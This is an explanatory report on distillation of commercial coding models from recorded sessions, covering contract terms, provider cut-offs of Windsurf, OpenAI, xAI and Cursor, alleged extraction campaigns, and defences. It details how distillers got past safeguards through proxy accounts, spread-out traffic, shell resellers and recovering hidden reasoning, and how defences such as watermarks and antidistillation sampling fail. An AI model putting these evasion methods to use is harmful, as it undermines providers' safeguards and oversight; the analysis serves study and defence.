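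OpenAI's definitions leave a similar gap for its own customers. "Input" is what the customer and its users submit, and "Output" is what the service produces from it. The agreement also excludes responses generated for other users from the customer's output. A company with an OpenAI account could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover GPT sessions that somebody else published.

Developers who use their own API keys create another gap. Cursor still handles the prompt and may record the session, but it didn't obtain the output under its own account. The developer is the provider's customer for that request and isn't training a model. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also bar individuals on ordinary Claude plans from using Claude to develop competing products, but a developer who leaves a privacy setting off is hardly trying to help Cursor compete with Anthropic.

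A tool company that passes sessions to a partner would find it harder to argue that it complied, because Anthropic's terms forbid customers to support a third party's attempt to train a competing model. If Cursor gave SpaceX sessions run by Claude to train Grok 4.5 before the two companies merged, this ban could apply to Cursor even if only SpaceX did the training. There is no public evidence that the data included Claude's output. Anthropic might also sue the partner for encouraging a breach, but it would have to show that the partner knew about the contract.

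### Proof and damages

Anthropic would have to prove that the tool company trained its model on Claude's outputs, but it often won't have copies of the sessions. When customers reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, Anthropic normally can't see their inputs or outputs. The exception is a group of "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs Anthropic may keep for safety reviews, even for customers who otherwise have a zero-data-retention agreement. These records could show what Claude wrote, but not what the tool company did with it.

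The standard terms don't give Anthropic a right to inspect a customer's training data. Customers must answer reasonable questions about compliance with its usage policy, but that policy is separate from the ban in D.4. Anthropic could demand the customer's records in a lawsuit or arbitration, but it would need some grounds to start one. An employee who had seen the training data would probably provide better evidence than any test of the finished model.

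Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits, even for a breach of D.4, and cap other damages at the past year's fees. Suppose a tool company paid Anthropic $200 million over the past year, and Anthropic claims that the company's new model cost it $500 million in profits. Anthropic could not recover those profits. It would need to prove a more direct loss, such as the fee it could have charged for permission to train, and could recover at most $200 million.

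OpenAI is in a better position because its May 2025 agreement lets it claim lost profits if a customer breaks certain restrictions, including the ban on competing models. The $200 million cap would still apply unless the customer had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberately training on GPT sessions after reading the ban might qualify.

OpenAI would still have to show that GPT's output caused the loss. The tool's maker might have won the same customers anyway because of the open base model it built on, its reinforcement learning or its low price. The best evidence would be a comparison with a copy of the model trained without the sessions.

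Suspending the customer is much easier, because Anthropic can do it if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking D.4, without first proving it. For a tool company whose users expect it to offer Claude, losing access could cost more than any award of damages.

### The charge of double standards

Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing and code, mostly without asking. Critics think it is hypocritical for them to forbid customers to train models on the output. A programmer whose open-source work helped teach Claude to code may wonder why they can't train a model on code that Claude writes.

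The courts have partly accepted the providers' view of their own training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use and so didn't need the authors' permission. He also ruled that building a library from pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

Anthropic's help article gives two reasons for its rule. The commercial reason is that customers who train rivals on Claude's outputs are using Anthropic's "infrastructure and investment" to compete with it, and Anthropic calls such restrictions standard across the industry. The safety reason is that a model trained on Claude's outputs won't have Anthropic's safety measures, and Anthropic can't see how people use it.

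The safety argument doesn't fit the rule very well, because the rule depends on whether a model competes with Claude. It would bar a careful company from training a safe coding model, but allow a careless one to train a summarisation tool that doesn't compete with Claude. There is some overlap between safety and competition here, since a summarisation tool can do less harm than a coding agent.

A better reply for the providers is that contract differs from copyright. Fair use allows people to learn from a book without the author's agreement, but it doesn't release them from a promise. Cursor agreed to Anthropic's terms in return for access to Claude, while most authors never made an agreement with Anthropic. The contracts also restrict the providers somewhat. Anthropic promises business customers that it won't train on their inputs or outputs, and OpenAI promises the same unless the customer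 agrees.

But some websites also have terms that forbid scraping. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had trained on users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic disputes the claims. If it argues that Reddit's terms can't stop it from training on public posts, a tool company may later use some of the same arguments against D.4. Anthropic could answer that its customers signed up and paid, whereas a scraper only visited a website. That answer would work against Cursor, but not against someone who trained on Claude sessions they found online.

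## When providers have withdrawn access: Windsurf, OpenAI, xAI and Cursor

Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, and later ended OpenAI's and xAI's. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, but it reached a new agreement before any cut-off took effect. In the Windsurf and Cursor cases, the provider acted because a rival was reportedly buying the tool company or had just bought it. Neither provider accused Windsurf or Cursor of training on its model's outputs.

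### Windsurf loses Claude

News broke in April 2025 that OpenAI wanted to buy Windsurf. Bloomberg reported a price of $3 billion, but neither company had confirmed the deal by early June, according to Zeff's *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf* (2025).

Anthropic released Claude 4 in May. TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* reported that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access on launch day, but Windsurf said it had none. Windsurf's users could still use Claude 4 with their own Anthropic API keys, but developers found this more expensive and complicated. Ronald Mannak, a startup founder who had used Windsurf since late 2024, switched to Cursor because Claude 4 was easier to use there.

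In early June, Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to the older models too. According to Windsurf's announcement, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), the company lost nearly all of its first-party capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with less than a week's notice. First-party capacity is computing that Anthropic itself provides to run Claude for a customer. Windsurf had some capacity with other companies that run Claude, but too little to meet demand.

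Windsurf removed direct access to the Claude 3 models for people on free plans and trials, who then had to use their own API keys. Paying users kept access, but Windsurf warned them of possible short-term capacity problems. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to give people an alternative.

Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, protested on X that "we wanted to pay them for the full capacity". Anthropic spokesperson Steve Mnich told TechCrunch that the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships".

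Two days after Mohan's post, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that the main reason for withdrawing access was the reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for customers who would stay. He expected the shortage to ease as Anthropic began using a large new cluster from Amazon.

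### Access returns after the deal fails

OpenAI's offer for Windsurf expired in July, and Google made a licensing deal with the company instead (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*). Google also hired some of Windsurf's staff. Cognition then agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, and Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, promised that Windsurf would have "full access to the latest Claude models" (SiliconANGLE, July 14, 2025).

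Two days later, all of Windsurf's paying users had first-party access to Claude Sonnet 4, while free users still needed their own keys. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) described the companies as "friends again". The restrictions on paid first-party access had lasted about six weeks from the June announcement. For Claude 4, which Windsurf had never had before, they had lasted about eight weeks.

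It is hard to say how much this damaged Windsurf. TechCrunch put its annual recurring revenue at $100 million in April, and SiliconANGLE put its annualised sales at $82 million in July, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Windsurf was also going through a failed takeover, and VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition* (2025) reported that several partners had backed away, so we can't attribute the whole difference to losing access to Claude.

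### Was Anthropic trying to prevent distillation?

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep Claude-generated data from reaching OpenAI, but neither Kaplan nor Mnich gave distillation as a reason.

This is a reasonable suspicion, because Anthropic would have had good reason to worry about the deal. If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, it could have acquired any sessions Windsurf had stored, including Claude's edits and tool calls. It would also have gained a team that knew how to use them, since Windsurf had just released SWE-1, a coding model whose training data recorded the actions of users and AI together.

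But cutting Windsurf's access was a poor way to prevent distillation, if that was Anthropic's main aim. Windsurf's users could still bring their own API keys, and Windsurf could still buy Claude from other computing providers, so both routes would produce more Claude sessions in its editor. Anthropic was also still selling Claude directly to OpenAI at the time, so OpenAI could get Claude's outputs without buying Windsurf, although it would have needed Windsurf or a similar tool to collect users' reactions to them.

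Anthropic's treatment of other customers also points to a different explanation. Cursor was already training its own models, yet Kaplan said he expected to work with it for a long time and rejected the idea that the two companies were competitors. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access when Cognition took it over, and Cognition went on to train its own coding model, SWE-1.5. If Anthropic had been worried that a tool company might train on Claude's sessions, it would have had similar reasons to restrict all three companies.

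The computing shortage explains why Anthropic had to choose between customers, and the expected sale explains why it chose to drop Windsurf. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a legal paper, points out that Anthropic also had an incentive to give less priority to other coding agents because it sells Claude Code. That may have made the decision easier, but Cursor competed with Claude Code too and kept its access.

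Anthropic had presumably considered that Claude's data could end up at OpenAI. There is no evidence that this drove its decision to withdraw Windsurf's access, and the case shouldn't be cited as a punishment for distillation.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model. This happened a few weeks after the Windsurf deal fell through. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on tasks such as coding and writing.

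An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, and called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for those purposes.

Anthropic complained that OpenAI had used Claude while building a competing product, but did not publicly accuse it of training GPT-5 on Claude's outputs. OpenAI was using Claude for its own staff, so this cut-off, unlike Windsurf's, didn't take a model away from outside developers.

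### xAI reportedly keeps going after its access ends

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, lost its official access to Claude in January 2026. In June, The Information reported that xAI had spent months training its coding model directly on Claude's outputs. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarised the report, xAI's engineers continued after January through personal accounts and an intermediary service called Blackbox AI.

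If this is right, it is the clearest case of copying among the four, and it shows that cutting off access may achieve little. Anthropic closed xAI's official account, but engineers could open ordinary accounts or send requests through a company that still had access. Anthropic would then have to identify who was behind those accounts before closing them.

The report remains an allegation. It is unclear from The Decoder's summary whether the outputs came from prompts that xAI wrote to collect training data, which would be direct distillation, or from engineers' everyday work with Claude, which would be indirect distillation. The summary also doesn't cover how much the outputs improved xAI's model.

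Musk's testimony is firmer evidence, but it concerns OpenAI's models. Earlier in 2026 he acknowledged in court that xAI had "partially" used them to train Grok, and described the practice as standard in the industry. He was under oath and the admission was damaging to his own company, so there is little reason to doubt it. "Partially" could mean anything from a few thousand graded answers to a large part of Grok's fine-tuning data.

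### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and closed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of November 12.

OpenAI gave two reasons for not trusting SpaceX to follow its terms. It said that Twitter, now also part of SpaceX, had broken its contract after Musk bought it. It also described Musk's testimony as an admission that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, and added that xAI's own terms are similar. That description goes further than the testimony as The Decoder reported it, since Musk could admit to using GPT's outputs without agreeing that he had broken a contract.

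Both examples concern companies Musk already controlled, and neither is about Cursor's conduct. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. The analysts thought OpenAI still had reason to worry, because Cursor could generate a large, concentrated stream of GPT's coding work and now had the same owner as Grok.

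OpenAI could act on this concern without proving that Cursor had done anything wrong, because their custom contract contained a change-of-control clause, which allows one party to leave if the other gets a new owner. Such a clause is useful to a provider because it's much easier to show that a company has been sold than to show what it has trained on.

The clause also gave OpenAI only a limited time after the sale to cancel. That window may have been 90 days, since OpenAI said it had set the latest date it could, and November 12 was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost its easiest way to cancel before it learned anything.

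Anthropic cut Windsurf's access in 2025 because of reports of a sale that never took place, so a clause that applied only after a completed sale wouldn't have given it grounds to act. Anthropic hasn't said which part of its contract with Windsurf it relied on.

### The notice period and the reversal

Cursor's users had much more warning than Windsurf's. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it said was the most its contract allowed, and kept its existing models running in the meantime. It said it would not supply its next model, Astra. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own keys after the shutoff.

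Customers who lost access had little legal protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, pointed out that the European Union's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. She also thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed to, because Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan.

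Musk responded that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the problem, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The talks seem to have worked. OpenAI extended the November 12 deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. In a post on X, reproduced in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said the companies had made "important technical progress" that let it keep its models in the tool. The whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, is now available there. The week of the announcement, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", a name it had already used for its own coding tool.

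OpenAI also said the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. A limit on using outputs would most naturally cover training, since that was the subject of Musk's testimony. But neither Constantin nor Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports any mention of training, recorded sessions or audits in the announcement.

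The "technical progress" is equally vague. It could mean that Cursor now keeps GPT's sessions away from the people who train Grok, or that OpenAI has better ways to detect copying. It may also be unrelated to distillation, such as safeguards against misuse of Astra. OpenAI became willing to supply SpaceX under new conditions, but we don't know whether those conditions would stop SpaceX from training on GPT's work.

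### Anthropic keeps supplying Cursor

Anthropic made the opposite choice in August. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing power to support Claude in Cursor.

In 2025, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access because a competitor was expected to buy the company. It is therefore surprising that Anthropic offered Cursor more help in 2026, when a competitor did buy it. By then, The Information had reported that the AI unit of Cursor's buyer had trained on Claude's outputs and evaded a cut-off.

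IDC's explanation is that Anthropic needs the computing capacity it rents from SpaceX, and that the value of this arrangement may outweigh its worries about competition from Cursor and Grok. If so, the shortage of computing capacity that hurt Windsurf in 2025 helped Cursor a year later. This is an analyst's inference that Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

There are other possible reasons. Cursor brings Claude a large number of paying users, and OpenAI's departure would have sent more of them to Claude. Anthropic may also have negotiated restrictions on training that it considers good enough.

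Anthropic ended xAI's access in January, but the relationship has since grown closer. In October, Musk said that SpaceX, part of the same corporate group as xAI, would use Claude Opus 5.5 in its AI agent, Grok Bot (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

### How the cases compare

| Customer and provider | Stated reason | Evidence of copying | Notice | Effect on users |
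|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, Anthropic (June 2025) | Reported sale to OpenAI; scarce computing | None made public | Less than a week | Free users needed their own keys; paying users faced possible shortages for about six weeks |
| OpenAI, Anthropic (August 2025) | OpenAI's use of Claude broke the terms | None made public; the complaint was about other uses | Not reported | OpenAI's staff lost general access; testing could continue |
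| xAI, Anthropic (January 2026) | Not reported by The Decoder | A news report that xAI trained on Claude's outputs | Not reported | xAI's engineers reportedly found other routes |
| Cursor, OpenAI (August 2026) | Doubt that SpaceX would keep to the terms | None against Cursor; Musk's testimony about xAI | 76 days, then an extension | Existing models stayed available; OpenAI withheld Astra at first |

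Outside users were treated most harshly in the Windsurf case, the one with no public evidence of copying. Windsurf had less than a week to find new capacity. Cursor had two and a half months, even though its new owner had admitted using OpenAI's models to train Grok. One reason for this is that the contracts differed, and OpenAI's apparently set a maximum notice period that OpenAI chose to use in full.

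Ownership and commercial interests explain these decisions better than evidence of distillation does. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and providers may have evidence they haven't published. But a tool company could reasonably conclude that its access depends heavily on who owns it and what else it can offer the provider.

### What happens to sessions already recorded

Cutting off access stops new requests through the closed account but doesn't delete the tool company's records. Suppose GPT, instead of Claude, had fixed the online shop's discount bug in Cursor in July 2026, and Cursor had stored the session. After a shutoff in November, Cursor would still have the 12,000 tokens that GPT wrote, the developer's complaint about gift cards and the finished fix. It could train on them at any time afterward, although the contract might forbid this.

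The company would lose only one of the four uses described earlier, grading by GPT, because grading requires new requests. It also couldn't have GPT take over its student model's unfinished work, as Claude did in Lauffer's experiment.

A long notice period gives the company time to collect more sessions. At the weekly rate that Liu and colleagues counted for Copilot, a tool would record nearly 150 million sessions in 76 days. If GPT ran a tenth of those sessions and the company could store a tenth of the GPT sessions, it would have about 1.5 million new ones, roughly 300 times the number of trajectories used to train Yang's student model. These numbers are illustrative, and there is no evidence that Cursor collected sessions for this purpose during the notice period.

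Providers therefore have to weigh protecting users against preventing copying. Advance notice gives developers time to change tools or adjust their work, but it also gives a company that wants to copy the model time to collect more session records. A sudden cut-off would limit that collection but disrupt people who had done nothing wrong, as happened to Windsurf's users.

Cutting off access also can't change a model that has already been trained. Grok 4.5, which was trained on a large amount of Cursor's data, came out in July, a month before OpenAI's notice. Cursor hasn't disclosed whether that data included GPT's output. If it did, ending the contract would not have removed what the model learned from it.

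Other routes to the same provider's models may also stay open, such as developers using their own API keys. IDC argued that requiring this would help OpenAI trace usage and enforce its terms, since it would have a direct contract with each developer. It would also help OpenAI see who was sending requests, and OpenAI could keep its own logs where its data policy allows. But the requests would still pass through Cursor's servers, so Cursor could record those sessions too.

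Withholding future models is probably the more effective part of a cut-off. Old sessions become less useful as a tool company's own model improves, because it has less left to learn from them. Sessions with a stronger model such as Astra would presumably be more useful for training, but Cursor can't record them without access to that model.

A provider may also gain more from threatening to withdraw access than from withdrawing it. While a tool company still depends on GPT, it has a reason to accept conditions, such as deleting old GPT sessions or letting an auditor check its training data. Once the company has lost access and moved its users to other models, OpenAI has much less to offer in return. The December agreement gave OpenAI a chance to ask for such conditions, but the companies haven't said whether the agreement covers sessions that Cursor recorded before it was signed.

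## Sessions captured by resellers and rival labs, and how providers respond

Claude sessions also reach companies that Anthropic refuses to supply. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic alleged that five Chinese AI companies had used real people's sessions to get training data from Claude. Some passed their own customers' requests to Claude, one bought transcripts, and one apparently set up a reseller to collect them. Anthropic says that because of its newer defences, such companies now extract at least 90% less reasoning. Most of these defences detect suspicious accounts or requests, so they do little against a tool company that buys access to Claude openly and trains on the sessions later.

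### Real users' work as raw material

Xiaomi, best known for its phones, also develops AI models called MiMo. Anthropic says Xiaomi saved MiMo users' conversations and coding sessions and replayed them through Claude to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 exchanges over 20 days in March and April 2026, and found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to the users.

If the online shop's developer had asked MiMo instead of Claude to find the discount bug, Xiaomi could have sent Claude the same request and code, then trained MiMo on Claude's solution. Anthropic says Xiaomi also had Claude rebuild developers' environments from the transcripts and judge the quality of answers, so one recorded session could provide solutions to imitate, practice tasks and grades. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one MiMo model, and then extended it, partly to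 attract sessions worth replaying through Claude. The main evidence for that motive is that most of the replaying began as the trial was ending.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly went further and gave Claude's answers to their own customers. A developer who chose Moonshot's Kimi might have received a reply from Claude without knowing it. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 customer requests and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek identified customers using its models in harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. Many of those requests were probably coding work.

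The users had no chance to object. One engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company thought they were using Kimi. The session contained internal code and working credentials from several major companies, and all of this data went to Anthropic.

Anthropic says that apps and routing services sitting between users and Claude logged sessions and sold them, and that SenseTime bought the transcripts from data vendors. A coding tool could technically log and sell sessions too, but Anthropic didn't name the intermediaries, and there is no public evidence that Cursor or Windsurf has sold sessions this way.

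MiniMax allegedly ran its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from Chinese companies, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the recorded exchanges for training. That may be right, but reselling models that people in China can't buy directly could also be a good business.

| Company | What Anthropic alleges | Did users receive Claude's answers? | Exchanges attributed to the company |
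|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Replayed its users' sessions through Claude | No sign of it | Over 400,000 in 20 days, March and April 2026 |
| Moonshot | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some exchanges | Yes | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Passed selected customers' requests to Claude and collected the exchanges | Yes | Over 12.1 million in 14 days, July 2026 |
| SenseTime | Bought logged transcripts | Yes, from the intermediaries | No figure |
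| MiniMax | Ran a reseller through a shell company | Yes | No figure for the reseller |

The totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek cover everything Anthropic attributes to their distillation, so customers' sessions may be only a small part of them.

SenseTime's purchases are the clearest case of indirect distillation, because Claude wrote the answers for people who wanted them. Xiaomi's replays are direct distillation, even though the prompts came from real work, because Xiaomi requested the answers to train on them. Moonshot and DeepSeek did some of both, since each answer served a customer but each company may have chosen Claude partly to keep copies of the answers.

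Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders can't examine its logs. Some companies' requests may have revealed their plans. SenseTime, for example, allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, so its requests would have contained details of the operation. When Lichtenberg (2026) wrote about the earlier accusations in February, in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, no court had tested them and Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit.

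Most public responses to the earlier accusations came from people outside the accused companies. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the accusation for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common technique and said Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese AI.

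In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology. China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers also saw a lack of evidence. These responses came before the September report, so they don't address its claims about customers' sessions.

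### Why ordinary work is hard to spot

The campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026 were easier to recognise from the requests. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, much faster than thousands of unconnected customers would switch.

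Alibaba's campaign, which totaled 151 million exchanges between May and July, showed similar signs. Its software added the same text to each request. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

Traffic from real users was much lighter per account. Xiaomi spread its 400,000 requests over about 1,500 accounts and 20 days, an average of 13 requests per account per day. Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests went through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about 6 per account per day. The average Copilot session makes 41 model calls, so most of these accounts could have looked like they belonged to people who coded only occasionally. A few accounts may have made most of the requests, but a volume limit strict enough to catch the average account would also block ordinary developers.

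The content of these sessions doesn't stand out either, because real developers ask about different codebases, change their minds and complain when an edit fails. Their sessions concentrate on coding and tool use, which distillers want most, but so do the sessions of many honest customers. Some of Xiaomi's requests would have looked stranger, such as those asking Claude to grade answers or invent both sides of a conversation between a developer and a model.

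Links between accounts are a better clue. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these companies relied on proxy services, which create accounts with false identities or use stolen API keys. Payment details, network addresses and other metadata can connect the accounts. But a proxy can hide training traffic among requests from unrelated customers, as one network with more than 20,000 accounts did. Companies that buy old transcripts avoid the risk of being traced through accounts, because they send nothing to Claude.

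A licensed tool company's traffic shows no anomaly, because the signs that would give away a proxy are either absent or a normal part of its business. Cursor sends Claude a huge number of requests because it has many users, and many of the requests begin with the same instructions because they come from the same harness. Cursor also pays its own bills, and Anthropic knows who it is.

A tool company that trains on its Claude sessions can send exactly the same requests as one that deletes them, so better classifiers wouldn't solve the problem of telling the two apart. Anthropic might notice if the company also used Claude to grade the output of the model it was training, but training a model to imitate Claude doesn't require that.

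### Blocking requests and hiding reasoning

When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace linked accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, so that it can close them together. Its classifiers block requests that look like extraction attempts, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. In February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people often exploited those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. It also shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud providers.

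Hiding reasoning limits what every customer can record, including a tool company that has done nothing suspicious. Other providers hide it too. In Interconnects, Lambert guessed that Google's Gemini stopped showing users its reasoning traces because Google feared distillation. Anthropic says some laboratories still recovered part of Claude's hidden reasoning, and the company has since added further restrictions.

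Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says that its new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. In a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic specified that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many ordinary coding sessions, with their edits, commands and test results, companies still collect.

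The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* reports that the company has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the full set of protections, and doesn't know how long the results will last. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so an undetected distiller would make the defences look better than they are.

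Even a 99% reduction could leave enough data to be useful. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by that much would leave about 1.5 million, or roughly 37,000 sessions at 41 model calls each. That is more than seven times the number of trajectories that raised Yang's student model from 7% to 40% on SWE-bench Verified.

Anthropic has also measured how much the hidden reasoning helps a student model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's Chinese account of the October post, reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. This is much more direct evidence than Raoof and colleagues' comparison of teachers, because both students learned from the same teacher.

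The loss of 8.6 points is substantial, but 71.8% is still a high score, and tool companies can record summaries if they request them. 许 doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much of the 71.8% came from Claude. Sessions recorded on Claude's default setting, which have no summaries, may teach a student less. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also found that students gained some ability from commercial models' summaries.

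These defences also make work harder for honest developers. Some had to update their software because of a feature called preserved thinking, which limits how new accounts can edit the history of a conversation. Anyone who gets a summary instead of the full reasoning also has less information for working out why Claude ran a command that broke something.

Radar Digital adds that the classifiers sometimes block permitted requests, and that since September 24 Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. That sounds tiny, but a coding session makes many requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% for each request and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in the shop session's 60 steps would be

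$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{60} \approx 0.058$$

or about 6%. The real chance is probably lower for most developers, because errors are likely to cluster in unusual sessions, and higher for the few whose work resembles extraction.

These defences also cost Anthropic revenue. 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that it acknowledges an incentive to do nothing, since distillers are paying customers. Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic's concern that copied models lack Claude's safeguards also applies to models copied from these two.

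### Marking outputs to detect later training

Since a provider can't see what a tool company does with its sessions, it might look for evidence in the finished model. It could do this by watermarking its outputs with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes watermarks as a way to identify distilled content afterwards.

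In one common watermarking design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then slightly favours one half. The split changes as the text goes on. About half the tokens in ordinary text come from the favoured halves, and the share is higher in watermarked text. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the same preference.

The provider could test for this by using the suspect model as a customer and counting. If $k$ of $n$ tokens come from the favoured halves, the strength of the evidence is

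$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If 5,300 of 10,000 tokens are favoured, $z$ is 6. A model not trained on marked text would reach that score by chance about once in a billion tests, if its tokens behaved like independent coin tosses. Repeated phrases and boilerplate code break that assumption, so a real test would have to correct for them.

Code also leaves less room for a mark than prose does. Claude can choose among several variable names, but a command needs the right file path and a function call needs its closing bracket. The mark would have to be mostly in names, comments and explanations, which a company could rewrite when it converts the sessions for training.

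A positive result also wouldn't show where the mark came from. The marked text might have come from public logs on GitHub, or the tool company's model could have inherited the mark from its base model. For example, Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and Anthropic accuses Kimi's maker, Moonshot, of distilling Claude. If Moonshot trained Kimi on marked text, Composer 2 might show traces of the mark even if Cursor never used its own Claude sessions.

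A separate watermark key for each large customer would help, because a positive test would then point to one company's sessions. But this is only a technical possibility, and Anthropic did not include watermarking among the defences it listed in September. Published comparisons of distillation defences don't show how well it works, because *DistillGuard* (2026) excludes watermarks from its tests and Libon and colleagues test a different defence.

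### Altering outputs so that they teach less

A provider could also try to make its answers worse training material while keeping them useful to customers. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a contest between a teacher that changes its answers and a student that chooses which ones to learn from. For a given estimate of how much each answer would teach, the teacher's best response has the form

$$\pi_D(y \mid x) \propto \pi_T(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

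Here $\pi_T(y \mid x)$ is the original chance that the teacher gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_D$ is the chance after the change. The value $v(x,y)$ is an estimate of how much training on the answer would help a student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The symbol $\propto$ means the new chances are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose Claude is equally likely to give either of two correct fixes for the discount bug. One clearly explains the cause and has a value of 2, while the other is a bare edit with a value of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the chance of the fix with the explanation falls from 50% to about 12%. The student learns less, but the developer is also less likely to get a good explanation.

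These methods adjust tokens as the teacher model generates them, using a small model in place of the unknown student. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the faster method that Allouah and colleagues propose had a running-time overhead of about 1.6 times, compared with 2.9 times for the best existing method. Either would be expensive for a provider that serves millions of coding sessions.

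Libon and colleagues report that one method, antidistillation sampling, reduced a student's accuracy on GSM8K by about 40% when the copier was passive and the provider accepted a 20% fall in the teacher's accuracy. When the copier cleaned the data and could make more requests, the student's accuracy fell by only a few percent at the milder settings. Allouah and colleagues found a similar weakness. Students that concentrated on the most useful answers reached accuracy roughly 50% higher, in relative terms, than standard tests had suggested.

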